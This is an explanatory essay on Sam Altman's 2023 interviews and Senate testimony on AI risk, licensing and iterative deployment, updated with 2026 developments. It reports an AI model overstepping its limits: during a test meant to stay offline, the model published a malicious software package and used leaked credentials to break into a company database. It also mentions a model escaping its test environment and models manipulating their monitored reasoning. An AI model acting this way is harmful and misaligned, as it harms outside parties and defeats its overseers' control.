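# Sam Altman on AI Risk and Regulation in 2023: Interviews, Senate Testimony and the November Firing

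## OpenAI after ChatGPT, and the March 2023 interviews with ABC News and Lex Fridman

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. He co-founded it in 2015 while running Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, and in 2023 he became the best-known public voice on the dangers of AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. It reached 100 million monthly users within a few months, compared with nine months for TikTok, according to a UBS study cited in Good Morning America's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks* (2023). OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023.

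The company had an odd legal structure. It began as a nonprofit and in 2019, as Mollman (2023), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns that other A.I. developers*, recounts, became a "capped-profit" hybrid with Microsoft as a major investor. Investors could earn up to a fixed multiple of their money, at first 100 times and much less for those who came later, and everything above that went to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept voting control and could even cancel the investors' equity. (The business is now a public benefit corporation, which SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (2026) names as OpenAI Group PBC.)

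OpenAI's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally at least as capable as humans. There is no agreed test for it. In OpenAI's February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Altman wrote of systems "generally smarter than humans". However, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that the company defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work.

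Alignment means making an AI system do what its developers and users intend. OpenAI's main alignment method in 2023 was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A model trained only on a large body of text contains a lot of knowledge but is awkward to use. So people compare two of its answers and pick the better one, and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind of answer they preferred.

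### ABC News: "a little bit scared"

Altman spoke to Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News on 15 March, the day after GPT-4 came out. He told her that people should be happy "that we are a little bit scared of this".

Altman worried about large-scale disinformation, and about cyberattacks now that the models were getting better at writing code. He also worried about how quickly jobs would change. He said humanity had adapted well to big technological shifts over a couple of generations, but some of these shifts might take "a single-digit number of years", and that was the part he worried about most. He expected other developers to build such systems without the safety limits, and said society had only a limited time to work out how to regulate them. Two months later he proposed licensing to the Senate.

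Altman did not share the fear of machines that make their own decisions and plot to take over the world, which Jarvis's audience knew from films. "It waits for someone to give it an input," he said of the model. "This is a tool that is very much in human control."

This was accurate for ChatGPT in March 2023, which answered each message and then did nothing until the user typed again, but it describes the AI agents of 2026 badly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examined four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests that should have run offline. Each run lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and the models alternated between reasoning and acting with no human turns. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 was assigned to retrieve a secret from a fictional target. After failing to find cryptocurrency to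 buy a phone number, it found a free email provider, opened an account on the public repository that supplies most Python software, and published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to get into a security company's database.

Somebody did give that model an input, but Altman's sentence left out how much a system might do before it needed another one. His dismissal of plotting machines holds up better, at least on this evidence, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight. It did find that the model was reckless and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let the task continue, but neither behavior requires ambition. OpenAI's own chief scientist no longer relies on the view of AI as a tool. "We may be used to thinking of AI as tools," Pachocki (2026) wrote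 in *An Alien Mind*, but he expects some agents to pursue objectives of their own.

### Lex Fridman: "some chance"

On 25 March, ten days after the ABC recording, the computer scientist Lex Fridman published a conversation of nearly two and a half hours with Altman as Lex Fridman Podcast's *#367* (2023). Fridman asked about Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long argued that a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work, will probably kill everyone because nobody will manage to keep it aligned. Altman replied, "I think that there's some chance of that," according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, and added that people who refuse to treat the danger as real will not put enough effort into solving it. He found significant logical flaws in some of Yudkowsky's work but recommended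 one blog post on why alignment is hard as well reasoned.

Altman was talking to Jarvis about a product on sale and to Fridman about a machine that did not yet exist, so the two interviews do not strictly contradict each other. But a viewer who saw only the Jarvis interview would have concluded that Altman regarded loss of control as science fiction.

Altman told Fridman that, as far as he could see, nobody had yet found a way to align "a super powerful system". RLHF worked at the current scale, but he was not sure it was even mostly an alignment technique, since much of its value lay in making the model easier to use. He said that better alignment techniques usually make a model more capable, and vice versa. He thought outsiders rarely understood this, and that people talked about alignment and capability as if they were separate directions of research. He considered it important that the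 degree of alignment increase faster than capability.

Alignment and capability work do overlap to some extent. RLHF is the obvious example, and Pachocki later added that researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only once they had built models that reason in writing. But neither "degree of alignment" nor "rate of capability progress" has a unit, so nobody outside OpenAI could check whether the first was outpacing the second, and a company that believes the two go together can count almost any improvement as safety work. Three and a half years later, Pachocki warned that progress in alignment "may not sufficiently outstrip progress in general model intelligence".

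Altman also discussed who should decide which values AI follows. He said there was a "hidden asterisk" when people speak of aligning AI to human values, because they mean the values they approve of. His ideal was something like a constitutional convention of everyone on earth that would set broad limits, within which countries and users could choose for themselves. He admitted that this was impractical as stated. He thought OpenAI would have to stay heavily involved, since it would answer for failures and knew more about what was coming. When Fridman asked whether power might corrupt him, he said "For sure" and added that any version of one person in control would be really bad. He said he neither had nor wanted special voting power or control of OpenAI's board, which dismissed him that November.

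### Timelines and takeoff

Altman and Fridman also discussed takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Altman asked Fridman to picture a two-by-two table in which takeoff begins either soon, say next year, or in twenty years, and lasts either one year or ten. Both men thought an early start with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. Altman said that OpenAI made its decisions to have the most impact in that world, and that he was "very afraid of the fast takeoffs".

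The preference for a slow takeoff is easy to defend, because a longer passage from human-level to superhuman AI gives researchers more time to study systems that are dangerous but still manageable, and gives everyone else time to adjust. The preference for an early start is much harder to justify, since it shortens the time left to prepare. Altman argued in the February essay that shorter timelines "seem more amenable to coordination" and make a slow takeoff likelier "due to less of a compute overhang", a sentence Lovely quotes in *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*.

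Compute overhang is existing computing power that a new AI system could suddenly put to use. If AGI arrives early, when training it takes nearly all the chips anyone can buy, its owners would need far more chips to make it much smarter. That would require new factories and data centres, which take years to build and are hard to hide. If AGI arrives twenty years later, when chips are cheap and plentiful, the first AGI would run on a small fraction of them, and its owners could multiply its resources a thousandfold in a week. By this reasoning, an early start leads to a slow takeoff because the supply of hardware limits it.

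In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Scott Alexander (2023) reconstructed a companion argument about software. If researchers find the efficient algorithms now, a future AI will have few easy improvements left to find and will have to wait for hardware progress. If they don't, it may find those improvements by itself and advance rapidly without anyone noticing.

Readers disputed the hardware step almost at once. In *Sam Altman: "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one commenter pointed out that if AGI came within a few years, companies would still have plenty of room to spend more on computing, which looks like a large overhang. Another defended Altman by arguing that after a ten-year halt in research, AGI might run on a laptop. That defence works as an argument against a halt, but it gives much less support to the idea that a developer should hurry.

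In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. Lovely, a journalist, estimated that 1% of that sum would nearly double annual spending on chip-making equipment. He argued that the plan plainly conflicted with Altman's essay from a year earlier, because if scarce hardware keeps a takeoff slow, making it abundant removes that limit. "Making compute cheaper speeds things up without any necessary increase in understanding," he wrote, and he invited Altman to say whether he had changed his mind. Altman's public retort to critics of the plan did not address this point about overhang. He said one can "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about why it will fail, as *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel,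 2024) reported.

Altman might have replied that more chips bring AGI sooner, as he wanted, but he wanted it sooner because chips would then be scarce. He might also have said that labs use every chip as it arrives, so no idle stock builds up. This is a better reply, though it overlooks that an industry able to produce ten times as many chips can also supply them ten times as fast during a takeoff. The objection seems right, and the gap between Altman's argument and OpenAI's actions has widened since. In a later comment on the LessWrong copy of the article, Lovely put OpenAI's 2025 computing deals at up to $1.5 trillion. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) reported that the company unveiled a chip of its own in June 2026.

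The claim about coordination has also been tested. In September 2026 Altman told staff that OpenAI might arrange a voluntary safety pause with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that agreement with competitors might be hard to reach. Having only a few leading labs makes such a deal conceivable, but short timelines also meant that those labs came to discuss it late, in the middle of a race.

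### The case for iterative deployment

OpenAI responded to this uncertainty with iterative deployment, releasing successively stronger models so that society could adapt and faults would surface while the stakes were low. Altman defended the policy in both interviews. His argument has three premises.

Altman argued that people and institutions adapt to AI only by encountering it. They "need time to update, to react, to get used to this technology", he told Jarvis, and in the essay he added that a gradual transition gives governments time to put regulation in place. He thought planning before that encounter works poorly because most expert predictions about AI had turned out wrong. He made the same complaint about early safety research, much of which was done before researchers believed in large language models.

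Altman told Fridman that OpenAI released its models early because "we want to make our mistakes while the stakes are low", and because outsiders find things that a company "could have never done internally". He gave the example of political bias in ChatGPT, which he was not proud of at launch. Users complained loudly, and some of those critics later told him that GPT-4 was much better. Early release was not meant to replace testing. OpenAI had finished GPT-4 the previous summer and spent the months before its release running internal safety tests and letting outsiders attack it.

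Altman told Jarvis that the downside would be much greater if OpenAI worked in secret in its lab, "made GPT-7 and then dropped it on the world all at once". People who had never seen GPT-4 would have no habits, laws or defences for dealing with its successor.

If all three premises hold, they support releasing models in small steps, but they don't support doing so quickly, as OpenAI was. Alexander observed that a real gradualist would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing the next. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was about to announce GPT-4. Nobody thought society had adapted to any of them.

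### Two objections

Every release also speeds up the competition. Alexander wrote that harmless chatbots "burn timeline" because they attract money and rivals, which brings forward the date at which AI becomes dangerous. He cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose estimate for superintelligence had moved from about 2043 to 2031, although he thought the shift was too large. If correct, it cut the time left for alignment research from twenty years to eight. A commenter in the LessWrong thread added that ChatGPT had shortened timelines while making coordination worse, which undermines the scenario in the two-by-two that Altman said he was aiming for.

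Altman told Fridman that rivals would take shortcuts but OpenAI would not follow them. He said it did not need to beat everyone, because there would be many AGIs, and its profit cap left it no incentive "to capture unlimited value". He conceded that he was a little afraid of companies without such a cap, but trusted that "the better angels" would win out. The essay went further, saying that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if deployment came to do more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race". OpenAI's charter also committed it to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first.

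These replies address how OpenAI behaved in a race, but the objection was that it had started one. Alexander tried to make a stronger case for OpenAI, that careful developers should move fast now to gain a lead, then use that lead to work on safety when dangerous systems arrive. He doubted this argument because no lead had lasted. Google, Facebook and Anthropic had language models comparable to OpenAI's within months. It was also hard to hold anyone to the promise to change course, because the essay named no measurement that would trigger the change.

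The other objection is that handling minor mistakes with weak models may not prepare people to handle serious ones with stronger models. A laboratory can study how to stop a chatbot from producing slurs, but it cannot study how to stop a system from designing weapons until it has a system that could. Altman did not claim that the lessons carry over automatically. He said that new techniques would be needed, that theory had a real role, and that the only way he knew to solve such a problem was "iterating our way through it" while limiting how many times humanity must get it right on the first try.

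That is a reasonable answer to anyone who would work from theory alone, but a weaker one to the possibility that the decisive faults appear only in strong models. Pachocki now calls generalisation the fundamental challenge of alignment, because smarter models meet situations further and further from their training and it becomes hard to be sure how they will act. He reports that reading a model's written reasoning, OpenAI's main safeguard, is becoming less reliable, partly because the models are getting better at manipulating that reasoning. Anthropic had described milder forms of its models' recklessness in earlier reports, which supports Altman's argument, since the problem was already visible in weaker models. But Anthropic's pre-release tests failed to show how serious the problem had become.

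### Where the policy stands in 2026

In 2019, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. It later called this "outsized caution", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the staged release of GPT-2 had already been iterative deployment.

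OpenAI changed its plans in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models escaped its test environment. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI gave two reasons for tighter safeguards, an incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming model Astra might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. Altman presented the change as a promise kept, writing in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outran safety. OpenAI still followed iterative deployment when it released Astra in September, but at first it limited the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers,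 as Axios had said it would in *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources, reported that by November many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. They were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some wanted to stop training new ones altogether. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Altman publicly praised his chief scientist's proposal for industry-wide limits on development.

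Keeping the strongest models inside the company would come close to what Altman warned Jarvis of in 2023, a GPT-7 that the public has never used. It might still be safer than giving dangerous abilities to anyone with an account. But the public would lose the contact with new models that his argument depended on, and the danger would remain. Mills notes that unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst incidents, including the Hugging Face attack. In 2023 Altman spoke as though the risk to the world began on release day, but for the strongest models it now begins in training and testing, before any user could find a fault.

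## The Senate hearing of 16 May 2023 and the proposal to license powerful AI

Two months after the ABC interview, Altman testified under oath to the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Blumenthal opened with a recording of a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. The other witnesses were Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a well-known critic of the AI industry, and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer.

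Several senators thought Congress had acted too late on social media, and they blamed Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. The senators therefore warmly welcomed an executive who asked for rules. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, could not recall large companies coming to "plead with us to regulate them", according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Afterwards Blumenthal told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs", as Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported.

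### An agency, a set of tests and outside auditors

Altman set out his plan most fully in reply to Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana. Kennedy told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might use the technology to kill everyone, and asked each of them for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day.

Altman said he would form a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and revoke licences if necessary. He would also write safety standards based on dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something seriously harmful. His example was testing whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. A model would have to pass specific tests before release. He would require independent experts to audit the results, so that nobody had to rely on the company or the agency alone.

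Altman's prepared statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), asked for less than he did at the hearing. It recommended that the government consider "licensing or registration requirements" above a threshold of capabilities, together with incentives to comply. Congress could have met that request with a register alone, which would tell the government about a model but, unlike licensing, give it no power to stop the developer. At the hearing, however, Lindsey Graham of South Carolina asked whether an agency should be able to put a company out of business by withdrawing its licence, and Altman said that it clearly should.

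In June Altman answered the senators' follow-up questions in *Questions for the Record* (2023). He now supported "registration, disclosure, and licensing requirements" for future generations of the most capable models, and compared these requirements to the licences governments require in aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking. He said disclosure would help policymakers anticipate developments while they designed the rules.

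The tests remained vague even after Kennedy asked in writing for a specific list of those a model must pass before release. Altman enclosed the GPT-4 system card, OpenAI's report on that model's risks, and described the company's review process. An internal safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. OpenAI sometimes set a numerical target, such as how often a model should refuse a certain kind of request, and at other times judged whether its understanding of the risks had "converged" on a reasonably stable point. Altman gave no list of pass marks, and wrote that OpenAI and its rivals were still researching standard evaluations for dangerous capabilities. His answer was candid, but it meant that an agency founded in 2023 would have had no agreed test for deciding when to refuse a licence.

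### Which models would need a licence

Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii could not picture a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. Altman replied that he wanted one for systems on the way to AGI, which he thought governments should treat as seriously as other very powerful technologies. He did not want one for "what these models are capable of today", so the plan would have placed no new duty on GPT-4 or anything else OpenAI was selling.

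Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked for a definition that could go into a law. Altman said the easiest was a compute threshold, based on the amount of computation used to train a model, but that Congress would have to keep adjusting it, for instance by lowering it as researchers found more efficient algorithms. He preferred a capability threshold, based on what a model can do, which he thought harder to apply but more accurate. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he named the ability to change a person's behaviour or beliefs and to help create novel biological agents.

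A compute threshold and a capability threshold can give opposite results for the same model. Suppose the law requires a licence for models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure President Biden adopted that October in an executive order on AI. A small biotechnology firm trains a model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on a trillion tokens (small units) of genetic data. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 6 × (7 × 10^9) × 10^12, or 4.2 × 10^22 operations. That is about 1/2,400 of the threshold, so the firm needs no licence. Under a capability threshold, the firm would need one if the model could help someone design a new pathogen.

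The example supports Altman's preference, but a compute threshold has a practical advantage. A developer can calculate how much compute a model will need before training begins, but can't test its abilities until it exists. In his written testimony, Altman asked for rules on development as well as release, and a licence to develop a model would have to rely on either a compute threshold or a forecast of the model's abilities. OpenAI's safety board used such forecasts, often based on the increase in computing power used to train a model.

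Read literally, Altman's persuasion example already covered GPT-4, although he had just told Hirono that he did not mean to license current models. Earlier that morning he had told Hawley that the models' ability to manipulate and persuade was one of his greatest concerns, with an election due the following year. Marcus had then cited an unpublished paper which found that opinionated language models change their users' views. Altman was speaking off the cuff and had asked to reply later, so it would be unfair to hold him to the wording, but in his June answers he still left the definition among the "many open questions".

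### The worst case and the six-month pause

Early in the hearing, Blumenthal quoted a line from Altman's blog in 2015 that called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs", said this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked Altman what his was.

The line is plainly about human survival, but Altman did not correct him and talked about jobs. He said GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature" and was good at tasks rather than whole jobs. He said it would automate some jobs entirely, and he expected the new jobs that followed to be much better.

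Marcus told the senators that he did not think jobs were Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never told them what was. Altman did not say until then that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which he said could happen in many ways, without naming any. He had been more direct with Lex Fridman seven weeks earlier, when he granted some chance that a superintelligence would kill everyone, and two weeks after the hearing he signed a public statement about extinction. His views had not changed, so he seems to have chosen not to lead with extinction at the hearing.

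Altman told Kennedy that his safety standards were aimed at the senator's hypothesis about AI killing everyone. Near the end, he asked for more discussion of future systems, which he said were "maybe not super far" away. Marcus, sitting beside him, vouched for his sincerity. But Altman had not corrected a senator who took a sentence he had written about extinction to be about jobs.

Hawley then asked about a March open letter calling for a six-month moratorium. Marcus, who had signed it, pointed out that it covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman rejected the idea, saying the letter had the wrong frame because what mattered was audits, attempts by testers to break a model, and standards that it had to meet before training. He asked whether, if everyone stopped for six months, they would then stop for another six. The rush transcript that Hendrix (2023) published as *Transcript*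 runs this answer into Hawley's question, but the official record attributes it to Altman.

The objection is fair, since a pause achieves little if nobody uses it to write rules. Hawley responded, speaking to Montgomery, that a pause might help people develop those standards. Altman also said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, so by his account the pause would have had very little effect on the company.

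Altman did expect a different kind of pause, in which OpenAI would at some point find something it did not understand and need to stop. He also allowed that training a model, and not just releasing it, might become dangerous. OpenAI's training pause of August 2026 fits that description well, though the company decided on it itself, whereas under a licensing law an agency could have made that decision.

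### Capture, uses and lawsuits

Peter Welch of Vermont asked what could go wrong with a new agency. Altman said it might slow American industry so much that China got ahead, or burden small firms with rules that only a company like OpenAI could handle. He wanted regulators to put the pressure on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, and to leave room for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects. Marcus agreed and also warned of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. He said Congress might appear to act while the burden of the rules served mainly to "keep out the little players". Hawley thought federal agencies usually ended up captured.

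Altman's exemption deals with part of this worry. A start-up that built on somebody else's model, or trained a modest one, would need no licence. But a newcomer that caught up with OpenAI would need one from an agency that OpenAI had helped to design. The exemption also conflicts with the capability threshold, because the biotechnology firm in the example above is the sort of company Altman wanted to spare, with the sort of model he wanted to license. He conceded that "you can still cause great harm with a smaller model" and that small developers would have to follow some rules. A compute threshold would exempt more of them but miss some dangerous models.

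Other exchanges showed how regulatory capture might start. Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run the agency, and Altman offered to send him names. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that the companies' scientists would "run circles around" any agency that lacked money and expertise. Altman told Cory Booker of New Jersey that having only a few companies at the frontier had some benefits, because there would be fewer to watch. That may be true, but the regulator would also be likely to depend on those few companies for its knowledge and staff.

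None of this shows that Altman proposed licensing to shut out rivals. Understanding AI made the more modest criticism that the proposal was not "ready for prime time", and Altman's June answers on tests and definitions support that criticism.

Montgomery wanted Congress to regulate uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The strictest rules would apply to the riskiest uses, such as those that could affect an election, and existing regulators could begin at once. She said a company that discriminated in hiring or lending could not use AI as an excuse. Hirono objected that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, which makes it hard to sort systems by use. Montgomery conceded to Graham that some tools might need a licence, and agreed with Booker that she could imagine the need for a specialised agency.

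Rules on how AI is used work well for a biased lending system, but they do little about a model that causes damage before it has any users, as unreleased models did in 2026. Altman's licensing plan was better suited to that danger, provided the licence covered development.

Hawley preferred the courts. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked, and proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Altman thought people could already sue but welcomed clearer laws. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more, and that existing law has gaps, such as on mass-produced misinformation. Hawley answered that the threat of a lawsuit is powerful in itself.

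In June Altman proposed dividing liability among AI companies, the businesses that build on their models, and users. Courts would consider whether the developer had taken reasonable precautions and whether the user had tried to get around them. This could work for injuries to identifiable people, but it is much weaker against a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and no court could undo it.

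### Equity, advertising and children

Kennedy asked Altman whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance, and added, "I have no equity in OpenAI." The answer made him seem to have nothing to gain from the rules he was proposing. It was true of shares in his own name, but a full answer would have included his indirect interest. In a December 2024 interview with the journalist Bari Weiss, he said he had a very small stake through an old Y Combinator fund and had once had another through a fund of the investment firm Sequoia.

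Altman was more careful about advertising. He told Hawley that OpenAI had no "ad-based business model", so it did not build profiles of its users or try to keep them on the product. He said the company would be glad if people used the product less, because OpenAI was short of chips. When Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever sell ads, Altman replied, "I wouldn't say never", though he said he liked subscriptions. He repeated in his June answers that OpenAI did not sell ads. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT.

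Altman told the senators that ChatGPT would not compete for attention as social media did, and gave its lack of ads as one reason. They can no longer rely on that reason, although he did not break a promise. The chip shortage was only ever a temporary safeguard, because OpenAI was working hard to end it.

Ossoff connected this to children. He said companies that earn more when people spend longer on a product tend to design it to hold everyone's attention, including children's, and he advised Altman to "get way ahead of this issue". Altman said he could not agree more. Users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but because children evade such limits, OpenAI also tried to make the product safe for them. In June he told Durbin that OpenAI trained its systems to refuse to produce content about suicide and self-harm, and wanted the systems to be "useful, not addictive".

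Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following Florida's suit in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and either assisted suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI faces more than a dozen private suits as well. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

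The courts have not yet tested these claims. If the states prove them, Altman's assurances in 2023 will look badly overconfident, because he had described protections against these same harms. The suits also support both sides of the argument between Hawley and Marcus. People could sue OpenAI without waiting for a new agency, but they did so only after the alleged harm.

### From licensing to "disastrous"

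On 8 May 2025 Altman testified to a different Senate committee, the commerce committee, at a hearing about beating China in AI. Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, wanted as little regulation as possible. Goldman (2025) reported in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could ‘slow down’ U.S* that Altman asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down". She noted the absence of references to AI safety, which he had mentioned dozens of times in 2023.

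He also rejected specific rules. According to the summary by Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, he said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release. Asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, should set AI standards, he answered, "I don't think we need it", but said it could be helpful. GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'* describes what he opposed more narrowly, as a requirement for government approval. On either account he had abandoned the first item of the plan he gave Kennedy, and on Lima-Strong's he had also abandoned compulsory testing. He suggested that the industry could work out its own standards, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Marcus had told the 2023 hearing that the big companies' preferred plan came down to "Trust us". In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*,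 Marcus (2025) called what had happened since then an about-face.

In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, thezvi guesses that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. That mood had changed by 2025. President Trump had made it a priority to remove barriers to AI, and Altman told Cruz that America's lead over China was "not a huge amount of time". China was now a reason not to have an agency, though in 2023 Altman had raised it with Welch as a risk to keep in mind while designing one. His earlier argument still favored licensing, because he had told Hirono that it was for systems approaching AGI, and those systems were two years closer by 2025. Competition with China might justify a faster licensing process, but it does not make a dangerous model safer to release.

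As of December 2026, Congress has not created a licensing agency, and no federal law requires a licence to train or release an AI model. Biden's 2023 order took a partial step towards licensing by requiring developers of models above the compute threshold to report their safety tests to the government, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Altman's praise in 2026 for industry-wide limits and his talk of a voluntary pause are closer to his 2023 position than to his 2025 one. But a company can leave a voluntary pause at any time, whereas the agency he described to Kennedy would have had the power to stop it.

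## The world tour and the statement on extinction risk, May and June 2023

The Senate hearing came early in a much longer trip. In Toronto the day before, Altman said it was "exhausting to always talk about the downsides and not the upsides" (Brownell, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman talks about AI’s promise and peril*, 2023). Over four weeks, he and an OpenAI team visited 25 cities in 22 countries to meet users, developers, policymakers and the public, according to OpenAI's *Insights from global conversations* (2023). The company's April plan had included only 17 cities, listed in ETCentric's *OpenAI’s Altman Talks Up Machine Learning on Global Tour* (2023).

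From Washington he went to Rio de Janeiro and then to Lagos, which Semafor described as the only scheduled African stop. He spent the following week in Europe, where he met Rishi Sunak of Britain, Emmanuel Macron of France, Pedro Sánchez of Spain and Olaf Scholz of Germany, according to an Associated Press report in Courthouse News. He also met Poland's prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki. Meijer reported in *EU’s von der Leyen to meet OpenAI CEO Altman on Thursday* that he would meet the president of the European Commission on 1 June, and Quartz later confirmed that they had met.

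Altman reached Israel by 5 June. He met President Isaac Herzog but spoke to Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu only by phone, according to Al-Monitor's *Israel’s Netanyahu calls Elon Musk, Sam Altman, pledges national AI strategy* (2023). He visited Jordan, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates within days. He met Indian Prime Minister Narendra Modi on 8 June, according to narendramodi.in's *CEO of OpenAI, Sam Altman calls on PM* (2023), and South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol the next day. He ended the tour the following week with stops in Tokyo, Singapore, Jakarta and Melbourne.

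Altman's requests varied from one government to another. In Seoul he urged Yoon to make chips for AI and to help write international standards, but also suggested cutting corporate regulation, according to Asia Financial's *OpenAI Chief Urges South Korea to Supply Chips for AI Boom*. Newman, Miller and Hughes (2023), in *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators*, wrote that he wanted regulators to rein in AI "but not too much", and that some sceptical policymakers saw the tour as a smokescreen. Altman would have answered the charge of inconsistency by saying that he wanted strict rules for one class of system and light rules for everything else, a position he had put in writing during the tour.

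### "Governance of superintelligence"

On 22 May Altman published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) with Greg Brockman, the company's president, and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Six days earlier Altman had proposed licensing by an American agency. Because such a licence would not bind developers in other countries, the three turned to international arrangements.

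They wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a joint project that many existing efforts would join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. A new international authority would back that agreement. It would cover any effort above a threshold of capability or computing power, and could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make them law. The three also wrote that nobody yet knew how to make a superintelligence safe.

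Companies and open-source projects would face no such burden below a "significant capability threshold". The three said the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that applying similar standards to these systems would weaken the focus on dangerous ones. They also said the authority should let each country decide what an AI may say.

The yearly limit was bolder than anything Altman proposed to the Senate, since it would slow down even a developer that had passed every safety test. But like his licensing plan, it lacked an agreed measure of capability, and a limit on computing power alone would leave developers free to improve their algorithms.

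### What a nuclear inspectorate does, and what it could do for AI

Their model for the authority was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body linked to the United Nations that promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that countries do not divert it to weapons. A country declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then visit to weigh and sample the material, fit seals and cameras, and compare what they find with the declaration. The agency looks for missing quantities as small as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb. If the findings do not match the declaration, it can report the country to the UN Security Council, but it cannot punish anyone or order a reactor to close.

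Inspectors could track computing power much as nuclear inspectors track plutonium. An Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 operations a second when training a model, or about 3 × 10^21 in 90 days. A developer who wanted to train a model with 10^26 operations in 90 days would need about 32,000 of these chips. With their servers and cooling, they would draw around 45 megawatts, as much as 35,000 American homes. Very few factories can make such chips, and a building that uses so much power is hard to hide, so inspectors could check developers' declarations against chip sales and electricity use. Altman and his co-authors thought that tracking both gave "some hope" that the idea was workable.

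The comparison gets weaker after that. An inspector can tell weapons-grade uranium from reactor fuel by sampling it, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or a weather forecast, so counting them reveals only what somebody could have done. Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed. If they halve the computation required each year, the 32,000 chips become 4,000 after three years. A finished model is a file, so unlike plutonium it can be copied, and a thief needs far fewer chips to run it than its developer needed to train it.

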